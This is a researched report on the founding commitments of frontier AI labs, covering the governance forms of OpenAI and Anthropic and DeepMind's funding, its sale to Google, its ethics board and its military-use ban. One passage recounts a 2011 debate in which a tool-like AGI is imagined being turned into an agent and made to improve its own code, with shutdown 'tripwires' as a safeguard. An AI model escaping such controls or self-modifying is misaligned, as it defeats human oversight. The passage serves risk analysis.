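# How private relationships shaped the founding commitments of frontier AI labs, and whether those commitments held

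## What counts as a founding commitment, and what records show it

Frontier labs are the companies and institutes that build the most capable general AI models of their time. Three of them, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, grew out of overlapping circles of researchers, entrepreneurs and investors. Many had worked together or invested in one another's companies, and a few belonged to the same family. A lab's founding commitments are the promises these people made when they created, sold or first funded it, about its purpose, its safety rules, who would control it and who could profit from it.

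Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in 2014. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a charity with backing from Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and five other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in 2021.

The founders expected their work to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and they expected it to affect everyone. But a handful of acquaintances wrote the first rules for it, often in private. On June 24, 2015, Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk a plan for a lab. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Five people would decide what that meant when it was unclear: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, eBay founder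 Pierre Omidyar and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The compilation *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* gives Musk's whole reply as "Agree on all".

That exchange created no company and no board. By November Altman was describing a different arrangement, in which he, Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever would be directors and two outsiders would join later. The value of such a promise depends on its form, which determines who can change it and who can enforce it.

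### Four forms of commitment

Public statements, such as launch announcements, statements of principle and safety policies on a company's website, are the easiest commitments to make and to abandon. The organisation can rewrite them, and outsiders can seldom sue over the change unless the original statement misled them as customers or investors. The main restraints are the fear of embarrassment and the staff and donors who joined because of the statement. One example is the launch text that Altman and Musk drafted in December 2015, which described OpenAI as "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns".

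A private contract term is stronger, at least between the people who signed it. They must normally all agree to change it, and any of them can ask a court to enforce it. Outsiders usually can't block a change or enforce the term, and they may not know it exists. For example, Google and DeepMind never published the agreement that held DeepMind's safety terms. A formal contract also has to specify its terms beforehand in a way that a third party, such as a court, can verify afterwards (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001, *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*). A promise to develop AGI safely hardly meets that requirement, unlike a promise to deliver ten cars by June.

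Founders can also write a commitment into the company's certificate of incorporation, the document filed with the state to create the company, or into its bylaws, which set more detailed rules. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Under the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation*, the board of a company with stockholders proposes a change to the certificate, and holders of a majority of the voting stock must generally approve it. The law textbook Open Casebook warns that a certificate is therefore not a "forever" contract. A nonprofit without stock can change its certificate more easily, by a majority vote of its governing body, unless the certificate also requires its members' consent. Founders can make a commitment harder to change by requiring a higher vote in the certificate, and removing that requirement then takes the same higher vote.

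Bylaws follow a similar pattern. The Delaware Code's *§ 109. Bylaws* (2023) gives stockholders the power to amend them. Under the Delaware General Assembly's *Chapter 437*, the certificate can extend that power to the directors or, in a nonprofit without stock, to the governing body. Directors and stockholders can sue over a breach of the certificate or bylaws, and in a charity the state attorney general can too.

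In November 2015 Altman told Musk that the new nonprofit's bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity". If the board could also amend the bylaws, it could either consent to a release or delete the rule, so the rule would restrain employees but would restrain directors only as long as they wanted to keep it.

A right to appoint or remove directors lets its holder choose who will make decisions, but it contains no promise about conduct. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* allows a certificate of incorporation to give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, whom the other stockholders then cannot remove without cause. Taking that right away requires amending the certificate, and the class gets a separate vote on any amendment that would harm its special rights. Anthropic's *The Long-Term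 Benefit Trust* describes such a class, Class T, which only a body of trustees may hold, though Anthropic also left a way for a large enough majority of its stockholders to change the arrangement.

The holder of a right to appoint directors can defend it in court, but outsiders can do little to make the holder use it. OpenAI's nonprofit can appoint and remove the directors of OpenAI's business. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that this control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did dismiss Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he was back within five days, so the episode also partly supports Weissman's point.

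### Nonprofits, partnerships and public benefit corporations

Who can enforce a rule also depends on the type of organisation and on its managers' fiduciary duty. This is their legal duty to act carefully and loyally for those whose property or business they manage. Under the three legal forms that recur in the labs' history, this duty requires managers to serve different interests.

A nonprofit has no owners. It can charge for its work and pay salaries, but it cannot distribute a surplus to private investors, and its directors serve its stated purpose. OpenAI's founding certificate declared that the corporation was "not organized for the private gain of any person", as Hayden Field and Adi Robertson report in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). Public officials mostly enforce these rules. In an agreement with OpenAI, the California Department of Justice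 (2025) said the state's attorney general has primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and ensuring that charities follow their articles of incorporation. Delaware's attorney general reviewed OpenAI's restructuring for more than a year before declining to object, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). One issue in Musk's case against OpenAI was whether a donor can also sue under the charitable trust rule that gifts must go to the purpose for which people gave them.

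OpenAI set up the business it created in 2019 as a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners invest money and normally risk no more than that. The general partner ordinarily owes a fiduciary duty to the partnership and its investors, according to Mondaq's *Duties of Partners in Delaware Partnerships*. But Delaware's statute, which the legal database Casemine reproduces, allows a partnership agreement to expand, restrict or eliminate such duties, provided that it keeps an implied promise of good faith and fair dealing. Founders can therefore use the agreement to put a mission ahead of investors' returns, or to put returns first.

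A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation gives its purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of ...", according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the stated purpose.

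Directors owe no enforceable duty to the public that is supposed to benefit. They meet the standard if a decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balance. In a private company worth $100 billion, that is a stake of about $2 billion. Once a company lists on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough, so going public makes this promise much easier to bring to court. A court might still not find a breach, because the directors have so much latitude.

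### Why people who trust each other leave terms unwritten

Much of what the founders agreed never reached any of these documents, which is common in business. For *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963), the law professor Stewart Macaulay interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers, mostly in Wisconsin, and found that companies often did without complete contracts even when the stakes were high. One packaging manufacturer audited its orders over several years and found that in 60% to 75% of them it had not agreed on terms with the customer or had not formed a binding contract. Macaulay reports that some businessmen objected to detailed contracts as a sign of distrust, and adds that businessmen may welcome some vagueness because it leaves them room to adjust later. One lawyer in the study, tired of hearing "We can trust old Max", thought the trouble was usually that the two sides had not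 reached an agreement they both understood, and seldom that Max was dishonest.

Economists call such understandings relational contracts. Baker and colleagues define them as informal agreements sustained by the value of future relationships. No court enforces them, so each side has to find it worthwhile to keep its word. Suppose that breaking a promise would gain someone an amount G today, that the relationship is worth V a year more than the alternative, and that the annual interest rate is r. If the relationship could continue indefinitely, its future is worth V/r, and the promise holds only while

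G < V/r.

At an interest rate of 10%, the gain from breaking the promise has to stay below ten years' worth of the relationship's value. The promise can fail because the partners fall out, which lowers that value, or because the gain grows large enough while they are still on good terms. The value of a successful AI lab can grow by a factor of thousands. Gibbons and Henderson (2016) add that a relational contract needs clarity as well as credibility. Two people can sincerely agree to use a technology for the good of the world and mean different things by it.

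Personal ties help with credibility. In *Economic Action and Social Structure* (1985), the sociologist Mark Granovetter argued that economic life is "embedded" in networks of personal relations, and that people prefer to deal with someone they know because their own experience of that person is detailed, reliable and easy to draw on. But he also warned that trust leaves people more exposed to abuse, and that conflicts grow larger when each side can call on allies.

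This literature only partly fits the labs. Macaulay's manufacturers could get by without contracts because they sold standard products that a buyer could test, the customs of the trade filled gaps, and a default was rarely disastrous. None of that was true of AGI. Macaulay expected careful planning where performance was complex and lengthy and its failure could cause great injury, as when an airline buys aircraft. By that reasoning, the founders of AI labs should have been among the most careful drafters.

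They left gaps partly out of trust and partly because time was short. On November 20, 2015, Musk and Altman were still discussing whether the lab should belong to Y Combinator, and OpenAI filed its certificate on December 8. Musk had told Altman in October that governance was "critical", so at least one of them saw the problem.

Unwritten terms cause trouble when the relationship ends. In Macaulay's study, the contract disputes that reached the appeal courts most often came from car dealers and others whose franchise a manufacturer had cancelled. They had no future business to protect, and some litigants also wanted to get even. A person in that position has to use whatever written records survive to prove what everyone once took for granted.

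### What the surviving records can prove

Lawsuits have produced the richest evidence. The exhibits in Musk's case against OpenAI include emails, text messages and draft ownership tables from the time, which are better evidence of what people agreed than their memories a decade later. But lawyers for each side chose the exhibits to support their own cases, and much of the negotiation happened outside these documents. For example, Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, began a November 2015 email to Musk with "Nice chatting earlier" and mentioned points from their phone call, but the email records only part of what they discussed.

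Some exhibits are hearsay. In September 2017 Shivon Zilis, an aide to Musk, emailed him an account of what Altman had said about a possible donation from Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The email is rather weak evidence of what Karnofsky intended, though it is good evidence of what Zilis told Musk.

Summaries also leave things out. The Verge's account of Altman's November 2015 board proposal omits the plan to elect two outsiders, which is the important detail for judging how independent the board was meant to be. The full text in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes it.

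OpenAI published some of the correspondence in March and December 2024, while defending itself against Musk. There is little reason to doubt the wording of those emails, but the selection may be one-sided, since a company has no reason to volunteer messages that hurt its case.

The record for DeepMind depends much more on interviews. Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis. Such access yields details that no filing contains, but it also gives Hassabis many chances to shape the story. Mallaby also interviewed rivals and critics, including Suleyman, Hassabis's estranged co-founder. A fact that Hassabis and Suleyman agree on deserves more confidence than one that only one of them reports. Press reports from unnamed sources are harder to weigh because readers cannot tell what the source saw or wanted. They become much more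 useful once a document or a named witness confirms them.

Official filings, such as certificates of incorporation, charities' tax returns and stock market prospectuses, fix dates and wording, and false statements in them carry legal penalties. But the filings rarely explain why anyone chose a term, and Delaware companies do not have to file their bylaws with the state. Some agreements have never been made public. For those, a participant's account may show that a term existed but not exactly what it required.

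### Five outcome labels

This report uses five labels to describe what became of a commitment. In an imaginary example, the founders of a lab called Harborlight promise an early investor that a panel of three outside scientists must approve every model release.

| Label | Meaning | At Harborlight |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | The occasion arose and the lab did what it had promised | The panel votes on every release, and the lab withholds the one model that the panel rejects |
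| Changed | The commitment survives on different terms | The lab keeps the panel but reduces its role to giving advice |
| Dropped | The lab put the commitment into effect and later ended it | The panel works for two years, and then the lab dissolves it |
| Never carried out | The time for action came and the lab did not act | The lab releases four models without appointing a panel |
| Untested | The occasion has not yet arisen | The panel is in place, but the lab has not tried to release anything |

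Each label applies as of a date and compares conduct with the commitment's original wording, so Harborlight's label could go from "untested" to "kept" to "changed" within a few years. The label does not show whether a change was wise, since the panel might have been bad at its job. "Never carried out" requires the most care with evidence, because if no public record mentions a panel, Harborlight may have failed to appoint one or may have appointed one in secret. Only a document or someone who was there could confirm which happened.

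## The circle around DeepMind, 2009 to 2013

DeepMind grew out of an old friendship, a meeting at University College London (UCL) and the network around the Singularity Institute, an American charity that warned about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, had co-founded the institute in 2000. The institute's name refers to the idea that a machine able to improve itself would soon become far more intelligent than people. Its conference, the Singularity Summit, attracted people who took that idea seriously when most AI researchers did not.

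### The three founders

Demis Hassabis closed his video game company, Elixir, in 2005 and began a PhD in neuroscience at UCL. There he met Shane Legg, a New Zealander whom Hal Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* (2019) calls "AGI-obsessed". Legg already had a tie to Yudkowsky's circle. He had finished his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, in 2008 and had won the $10,000 Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence Prize.

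On October 31, 2009, Legg gave a lecture to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. Wood (2009) summarised it two days later in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*. Legg assumed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would perform a million billion operations a second, researchers would have powerful learning algorithms, and neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from rewards. Many groups would then be building brain-like AGI. The most promising would get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster than a desktop, and a superintelligent machine might appear suddenly. But Legg expected "no practical theory of Friendly AI" by then. Friendly AI was the Singularity Institute's term for a design that would stay safe for humanity however intelligent the machine became.

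Wood's summary is strong evidence of what Legg believed a year before DeepMind opened. Wood does not mention Hassabis, so the summary is no evidence that Hassabis attended the lecture or that it brought the two men together.

Mustafa Suleyman had the weakest links to the Singularity Institute of DeepMind's founders. He and Hassabis had been friends since Hassabis was at school. According to Hodson, Hassabis told him then that the world needed grand simulations to solve its toughest social problems. Mallaby writes that Hassabis recruited him to DeepMind with a pitch over a poker game. Suleyman cared more about practical problems, such as the equipment that hospital nurses used, than about superintelligence. Yet according to a *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine* on LessWrong (2026), Mallaby found that Suleyman was the keenest of DeepMind's leaders to press Google, the company's buyer, for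 an ethics and safety board.

### The Singularity Summit and Peter Thiel

Peter Thiel, the billionaire co-founder of PayPal, funded the Summit. The New Atlantis reported from the 2009 event that he shared a panel with Yudkowsky and talked about getting on board with the Singularity to "save the world".

Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation. In August 2010 he spoke in San Francisco on "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI". Earlier researchers had tried to write down all the rules of thought or to copy the brain's physical networks. Hassabis proposed imitating the general methods the brain uses to process information, such as replaying experiences during sleep to learn from them. The name DeepMind appeared in public for the first time on his opening slide. Hodson calls the lecture an alibi, because Hassabis mainly wanted a minute with Thiel.

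*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times investigation that drew on more than 80 interviews, reports that Yudkowsky introduced them. The *Book Review* of Mallaby's biography on the blog Millicosm (2026) adds that Legg had first introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the Summit. The two accounts are consistent with each other and with Mallaby's remark that Hassabis was "never part of the Singularity crowd", since an outsider would have needed Legg's help. But neither account quotes Yudkowsky, and Metz and colleagues give no source for the introduction they report.

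Accounts of the pitch differ slightly. Hassabis told the Times that he had noticed a chessboard at a party in Thiel's house and had planned chess as his "unique hook". "I was preparing for that meeting for a year," he said. Mallaby said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* that Hassabis raised the balance between bishop and knight when he met Thiel at the conference. Thiel then invited him to his house for the next day, and Hassabis did not describe the company until that visit.

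Thiel and his venture capital firm, Founders Fund, invested £1.4 million in DeepMind, then about $2.25 million. Hodson puts DeepMind's total raise at £2 million, so Thiel and the firm supplied 70%. Luke Nosek, a partner at the firm, championed the deal, according to Shortform's *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview.

It is less clear how much of DeepMind this money bought. Mallaby told the Council that Thiel got 50% for $2 million. If £1.4 million bought half the company, £2 million at the same price would have bought about 71% and left the founders with a minority from the start. Mallaby may have been rounding, or all the first investors together may have received the 50%. On any of these readings, the founders sold a large part of DeepMind very cheaply.

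### Jaan Tallinn's money and seat

The best primary evidence of the Singularity Institute's influence comes from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer. He was a founding engineer of Skype and sold his shares when eBay bought it in 2005, as he recalled on the website Edge. In May 2011 he spoke by phone with Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Dario Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, Tallinn later helped to fund. In *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, a paraphrased transcript edited by Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Tallinn calls the institute "the first group to bring this problem to my attention". He adds that the AI developers he had talked to weren't necessarily aware of the problem.

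Tallinn's fund missed DeepMind's first funding round, joined the second and third, and ended up with about 1% of the company. Accounts of DeepMind's origins sometimes list him with Thiel as a founding investor, and he corrected one of them in an online discussion titled *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*.

Tallinn also joined DeepMind's board. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's short biography, *Jaan Tallinn*, lists him as a former director, and *Jaan Tallinn*, from the Singaporean AI conference SCAI, calls him an "investor director", which usually means a director chosen by investors. The seat gave him a vote and a chance to argue for caution, but with 1% of the shares he could not have forced the founders to do anything.

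Tallinn saw such a stake as a way to "displace money that doesn't care", as he told Semafor in *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023). A lab that raises a million pounds from someone worried about safety has less need to raise it from someone who will demand a product. But the worried investor's money also helps the lab move faster, and it protects the lab from such demands only while there is enough of it. DeepMind outgrew its first backers within about three years. By 2023, according to the headline of Semafor's article, Tallinn thought he had failed.

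### How Elon Musk became an investor

Hassabis met Elon Musk through Thiel. Founders Fund had also invested in SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and about two years after the Summit both men attended a conference the fund organised. In Metz and colleagues' account, Hassabis then arranged a tour of SpaceX, and over lunch in its cafeteria Musk explained that he wanted to colonise Mars as a refuge from dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there. Musk had not considered that danger and was speechless. Mallaby's account is nearly the same.

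Musk soon invested, breaking his informal rule against backing companies he did not run. Metz and colleagues say he wanted to be closer to the technology's creation. In *From academia to industry*, Legg confirms that both Musk and Thiel invested in DeepMind. The size of Musk's investment remains unclear, though the Millicosm reviewer calls his stake small. None of these accounts describes him as a board member.

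The lunch also had a larger, accidental effect. Musk boasted about his investment to his friend Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, and according to both reviews of Mallaby's book, this helped bring DeepMind to the attention of Google, which later bought it.

### What they believed about the danger

Unlike most investors and researchers in 2010, all of these people thought that AGI was possible and would matter enormously, but they disagreed about what to fear. In his talk at the 2009 Summit, Thiel said his biggest worry, ahead of a robot uprising, was that the Singularity would take too long, because the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline. For someone with that view, investing in DeepMind was a way to speed up AGI.

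Yudkowsky's institute wanted the theory of Friendly AI worked out first. In 2010 it could still cooperate with Thiel, because he funded its work and both wanted people to take AGI seriously. Their disagreement later became open hostility. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* reports that Thiel said in a September 2025 lecture that the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite who wants to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer".

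In written answers to an interviewer in 2011, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" and gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. Asked how likely it was to wipe out humanity soon afterwards, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that nobody had a good estimate. But he doubted that anyone could solve safety before human-level AI was built. Researchers did not yet agree on what intelligence was or how such an AI would work, so he expected abstract analysis of its dangers to be very shaky. On that view, it made sense to build AGI while worrying about it, because researchers would learn from the work what they needed to make safe.

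Hassabis hoped for a single project. Mallaby, as quoted in the LessWrong review, says that Hassabis imagined gathering elite scientists at a secluded research centre to create safe superintelligence. This plan depended on other capable people joining, or at least not starting rival labs.

Tallinn's exchange with Karnofsky and Amodei, which continued by email until June 2011, contains the most detailed reasoning. Tallinn put the chance that an AGI disaster would kill people like himself "in double digits", meaning at least 10%, and compared the situation to defusing a bomb. Amodei was not convinced. He thought the ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI were so vague that they would most likely not apply to what actually happened, and he warned that trying to defuse the bomb might set it off.

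Karnofsky made a more specific objection, based on an imagined AGI that works like Google Maps. The user gives it a goal, and it predicts the result of each possible action and displays the one that scores best, but it never acts itself. He argued that a greedy or malicious user could do terrible harm with this system, and that research on Friendly AI would do nothing to prevent it. Tallinn replied that a programmer could turn the system into an agent by adding a trivial program to carry out its recommendations. He also thought its owners would be tempted to ask it how to improve its own code, and that competition with other groups would add to the temptation. Karnofsky expected an unscrupulous owner to ask for weapons first. He also doubted the system could easily improve on the human method of prediction, which had taken millions of years of trial and error to develop.

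The two positions call for different promises from a lab. If Karnofsky was right, the main question was who would control the system and who could stop them, which a board or a contract could help with. Tallinn wanted developers who understood the danger, and technical tools such as "tripwires" that would shut a machine down if it behaved unexpectedly. An oversight board can demand such tools, but someone has to invent them first.

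### Whether the network mattered

Mallaby argues that DeepMind had "no plan B" in 2010, because nobody else was crazy enough to fund a company whose first product was more than a decade away. This is plausible, and Thiel's 70% share of the money supports it, but it is a biographer's judgment, made long after the event about a company that had succeeded. Testing it properly would require the names of conventional investors who turned DeepMind down in 2010, and Mallaby named none at the Council. He tells a story about a London venture capitalist who plied Hassabis with drink at lunch and then offered him a job as a currency trader, but that story is about Elixir in the late 1990s. It shows how little London's investors understood startups then, but not what they would have said about DeepMind over a decade later.

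DeepMind eventually raised money from other investors too. LittleSis, a database of business and political connections, lists the venture capital firm Horizons Ventures and the entrepreneur Scott Banister among its early owners. So the circle's help was probably decisive only for the first round, when it gave Hassabis access to one unusual investor.

Concern about safety explains little of Thiel's decision to invest. According to the LessWrong review, he was comfortable backing DeepMind in 2010 partly because the bet was so contrarian. He was unenthusiastic about its location and compared investing in AI in Britain to investing in Cambodia, according to another *Book Review*, on the Substack newsletter AI Book Review. By late 2012 he had decided against investing more because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. Mallaby adds that Thiel's partners wanted to know where the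 product was. Hassabis was by then spending half his time raising money in California, which he hated, and he concluded that he would have to sell the company.

### Promises before the sale

Hassabis made one promise about control in these years. Metz and colleagues report that he had always told his employees DeepMind would remain independent, which he thought was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. The promise held until Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Employees had only his word, and nothing in these accounts suggests that they could have enforced it.

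DeepMind's mission statement, to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else, contained no safety condition, and the accounts of Thiel's, Tallinn's and Musk's investments don't mention one. An unpublished shareholders' agreement could have included one, but the earliest written safety terms that Hodson and the Times describe come from the talks with Google, which began around the end of 2012. Hodson dates the first signed safety agreement to the year before the sale.

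The investors had little reason or power to ask for a safety term earlier. Thiel, who had the most money in the company, wanted AGI sooner, while Tallinn and Musk held small stakes. Hassabis and his co-founders believed they were uniquely placed to protect the world because they understood the risks, so they probably saw little need for a contract to restrain themselves. They began to insist on written conditions when somebody else was about to own the company.

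## The safety terms of Google's purchase of DeepMind, 2013 to 2015

DeepMind's founders spent much of 2013 negotiating the company's sale to Google. They wanted Google's money and computers, but also written limits on what Google could do with their work. Neither company has published the terms, so the evidence comes from Hassabis's later interviews and reporters' anonymous sources.

### The rival bidders

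The founders' bargaining power depended partly on how badly they needed a buyer. Mallaby writes that fundraising had convinced Hassabis he would have to sell. Hodson reports that Hassabis had a choice, because DeepMind had plenty of cash and he had outlined a game-design business to fund the research. Both accounts could be true, since the cash would have let him refuse a bad offer, but a games company could hardly have paid for computing power on Google's scale.

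DeepMind had two bidders, Google and Facebook. According to Metz and colleagues, the founders set two conditions: nobody could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists would oversee its AGI. Google offered $650 million and accepted the conditions. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, offered the founders a bigger payout but rejected the conditions. Hassabis told TIME in November 2022 that he had turned down more money from Facebook partly because Google was "very happy to accept" DeepMind's ethical red lines.

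That story flatters Hassabis, and the unnamed sources behind the other account may also benefit from their version. Press reports disagree about whether Facebook was still bidding at the end. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* reports that Facebook courted DeepMind in 2012 but the deal fell through, while Silicon Republic's *Google acquires AI start-up DeepMind Technologies for US$500m* (2014) reports that Google beat Facebook to the purchase. The difference matters because DeepMind would have had far more leverage over terms if Facebook was still bidding than if it had dropped out a year earlier.

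Suleyman did much of the bargaining over the safety board. Given his practical interests, he was probably thinking as much about what a giant company might do with ordinary AI as about AGI.

Musk tried to stop the sale by having one of his companies, Tesla or SpaceX, absorb DeepMind. He already held some DeepMind shares and did not want Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, to control its technology. But neither Tesla nor SpaceX had anything like Google's computers or research staff. His plan would also have left one company in control of DeepMind's work, with Musk in charge instead of Page.

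### The price

Google confirmed the purchase on January 26, 2014, but did not confirm the price. The same day, Payne (2014), in *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind*, relayed a report from the technology site Re/code that the price was $400 million and that Page had led the deal himself. A day later, Silicon Republic put the price at more than $500 million. Hodson gives $600 million, and Metz and colleagues give a still higher figure for Google's offer.

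None of these accounts explains the $250 million gap. Some figures may include payments that the founders and early staff would receive only if they stayed for several years. Hodson reports that such payments existed, that Hassabis's stock was probably worth around £100 million, and that Alphabet, Google's parent company since 2015, had reportedly delayed the founders' payment dates by two years.

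Early investors made a return of 5,000%, according to Hodson. That would have turned Thiel's £1.4 million into about £71 million, roughly a fifth of a $600 million price at the exchange rate of the time. Tallinn's 1% would have brought him between $4 million and $6.5 million. Unlike the investors, the founders could not take their money and leave, because their payments were delayed. This gave them a financial reason to stay on good terms with the company they were supposed to restrain.

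### What Google agreed to

Of the safety terms, the oversight board has the most evidence behind it. The public learned of it through a leak to The Information, a technology news site. Senior people at DeepMind later confirmed that the board existed but did not describe its powers.

The evidence for a ban on military use is also fairly strong. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) told Hassabis that he had signed a contract in 2014 barring Google from using DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and asked whether he had compromised. Hassabis said no and defended the company's new policy, but he did not dispute that the contract had contained the ban. Reports often say the ban also covered surveillance, but Perrigo mentions only military and weapons purposes, so its exact scope remains uncertain.

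The most ambitious term has the weakest support. Hodson reports that in the year before the sale, Google and DeepMind signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement drafted by senior barristers in London. It prevented Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own. If DeepMind ever created AGI, control of the core technology would go to a panel called the Ethics Board. All of this comes from one unnamed person familiar with the deal, who also said the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing. A second unnamed source said all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement and said only that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days".

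If that account is right, the founders got Google to agree to pay hundreds of millions of dollars for a company whose stated aim was to build AGI, without gaining control of any AGI the company built.

The agreement would have had a serious weakness if Google and DeepMind were its only parties. Google owned all of DeepMind's shares after the sale, and a sole shareholder can normally replace a company's directors. Directors chosen by Google could then have agreed to cancel the contract, and no outsider would have had the right to object. The barristers may have guarded against this, for example by making the founders parties in their own right, but Hodson does not describe any such protection.

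Someone would also have to decide when the agreement took effect. Hassabis told Perrigo that he defines AGI as a system with all human cognitive capabilities. His test is whether it could have come up with general relativity from the information Einstein had. Others in the industry mean a system that can do economically valuable work better or more cheaply than a person. Under the second definition, the board might take control years earlier, when the technology was already earning Google a great deal of money. If the contract left AGI vaguely defined, Google could have argued that DeepMind's latest system did not qualify.

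The founders had other leverage. Hodson points to the loyalty of DeepMind's researchers, who might follow Hassabis to a competitor, and to the good publicity DeepMind brought Google. Page was also sympathetic. But this protection, like any relational contract, could fail if Google had enough to gain by ignoring the founders.

### The meeting at SpaceX

Musk hosted the safety board's meeting at SpaceX in August 2015. Page attended, along with Eric Schmidt, Google's executive chairman, and Reid Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder who had worked with Thiel at PayPal. Metz and colleagues report that Suleyman gave a presentation about the public anger he expected AI to cause. He warned that people who lost their jobs would blame Google and argued that the company should share its wealth through a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Musk agreed with him. Schmidt thought the worries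 were overblown, and Page expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed.

The argument led to no decision, and there was probably little the board could have decided. DeepMind had not built AGI, so the board had nothing to take control of. Suleyman's proposal concerned Google's profits, which were a matter for Google's own directors. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, later said that the board met once, informally, and that the company then effectively abandoned it.

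The choice of board members made a second meeting harder. In June 2015, weeks before he hosted the board, Musk replied "Agree on all" to Altman's plan for a new AI lab. He also fell out with Page. According to Metz and colleagues, the two argued at Musk's birthday party that July, and Page called him a "speciesist" for putting humans ahead of future digital life. In December Musk helped launch OpenAI, with Hoffman among its backers, which made it hard for DeepMind to keep briefing either man about its most sensitive work.

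These accounts don't show that Musk or Hoffman misused what they heard at SpaceX, but the safety board's design was flawed. Britain's Companies Act 2006 required DeepMind's directors to avoid conflicts between the company's interests and their own, including over the use of its information. Musk and Hoffman were not joining the board of directors, and no published term placed a similar duty on members of the safety board. They were apparently free to hear DeepMind's plans in August and fund a competitor in December.

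Google's representatives had a conflict of interest too, because Page and Schmidt ran the company that the board was supposed to check. If the founders also sat on the board, as Hodson's source said, they would have been judging their own research while waiting for payments from Google.

The founders had reasons to invite people like Musk. In 2014 few people outside the field took AGI seriously, and many of those who did were already investing in it. The founders may also have thought that giving Musk a role could keep him from starting a rival to the single project Hassabis wanted. But Musk could leave at any time, and DeepMind got no promise from him in return for the invitation.

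### Google's silence about the board

The secrecy began with the sale. In *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, Lin and Selinger (2014) asked what worried DeepMind so much that it had insisted on an ethics board. They noted that Google had bought seven robotics companies in December 2013 alone, including Boston Dynamics, which held contracts with the US military. They wrote that the board might be a basic precaution or a desperate attempt to prevent human extinction. It was also possible that Google only wanted to improve its search engine, and outsiders could not tell which explanation was right.

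The Guardian repeatedly asked both companies who was on the board, what it discussed and whether it had met. The only on-the-record answer came in January 2016, when Hassabis confirmed that the board had convened but did not name its members. His answer was accurate, since the board had met at SpaceX five months earlier. But people could reasonably have assumed from it that a working board was overseeing DeepMind, when one of the board's members had just helped to found a rival.

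Keeping the members' names private may once have been justified, because it protects members from lobbying. But it also meant that outsiders could not tell when the board stopped meeting. In 2019 Hodson still described the board as having control over any future AGI. The agreement may still have been in force then, with a board that existed formally but did not function. From 2015 the founders sought other forms of independent oversight from Google, without success.

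### The weapons ban becomes a company policy

The ban on military use lasted longer. It covered DeepMind's technology, so it did not stop the rest of Google from working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage for targeting. In 2018 several employees resigned over Maven and many others protested. Google decided not to renew the contract (Fortune, 2026).

Google then published its AI Principles, which ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms. The principles covered the whole company but were weaker than the DeepMind contract. They allowed other military work, which the contract, as Perrigo describes it, did not, and Google could rewrite them without anyone's consent. In the same year, Hassabis, DeepMind and Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, signed a public pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or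 use of lethal autonomous weapons.

In February 2025 Google removed the section on weapons and surveillance from its principles, and Hassabis co-wrote the announcement. By Perrigo's account, the private ban had already stopped working by then. TIME had reported in 2024 that Google was selling its services to Israel's military. No one has said publicly when or how Google and DeepMind ended the contractual term. Perrigo says only that DeepMind had "restructured" since the sale.

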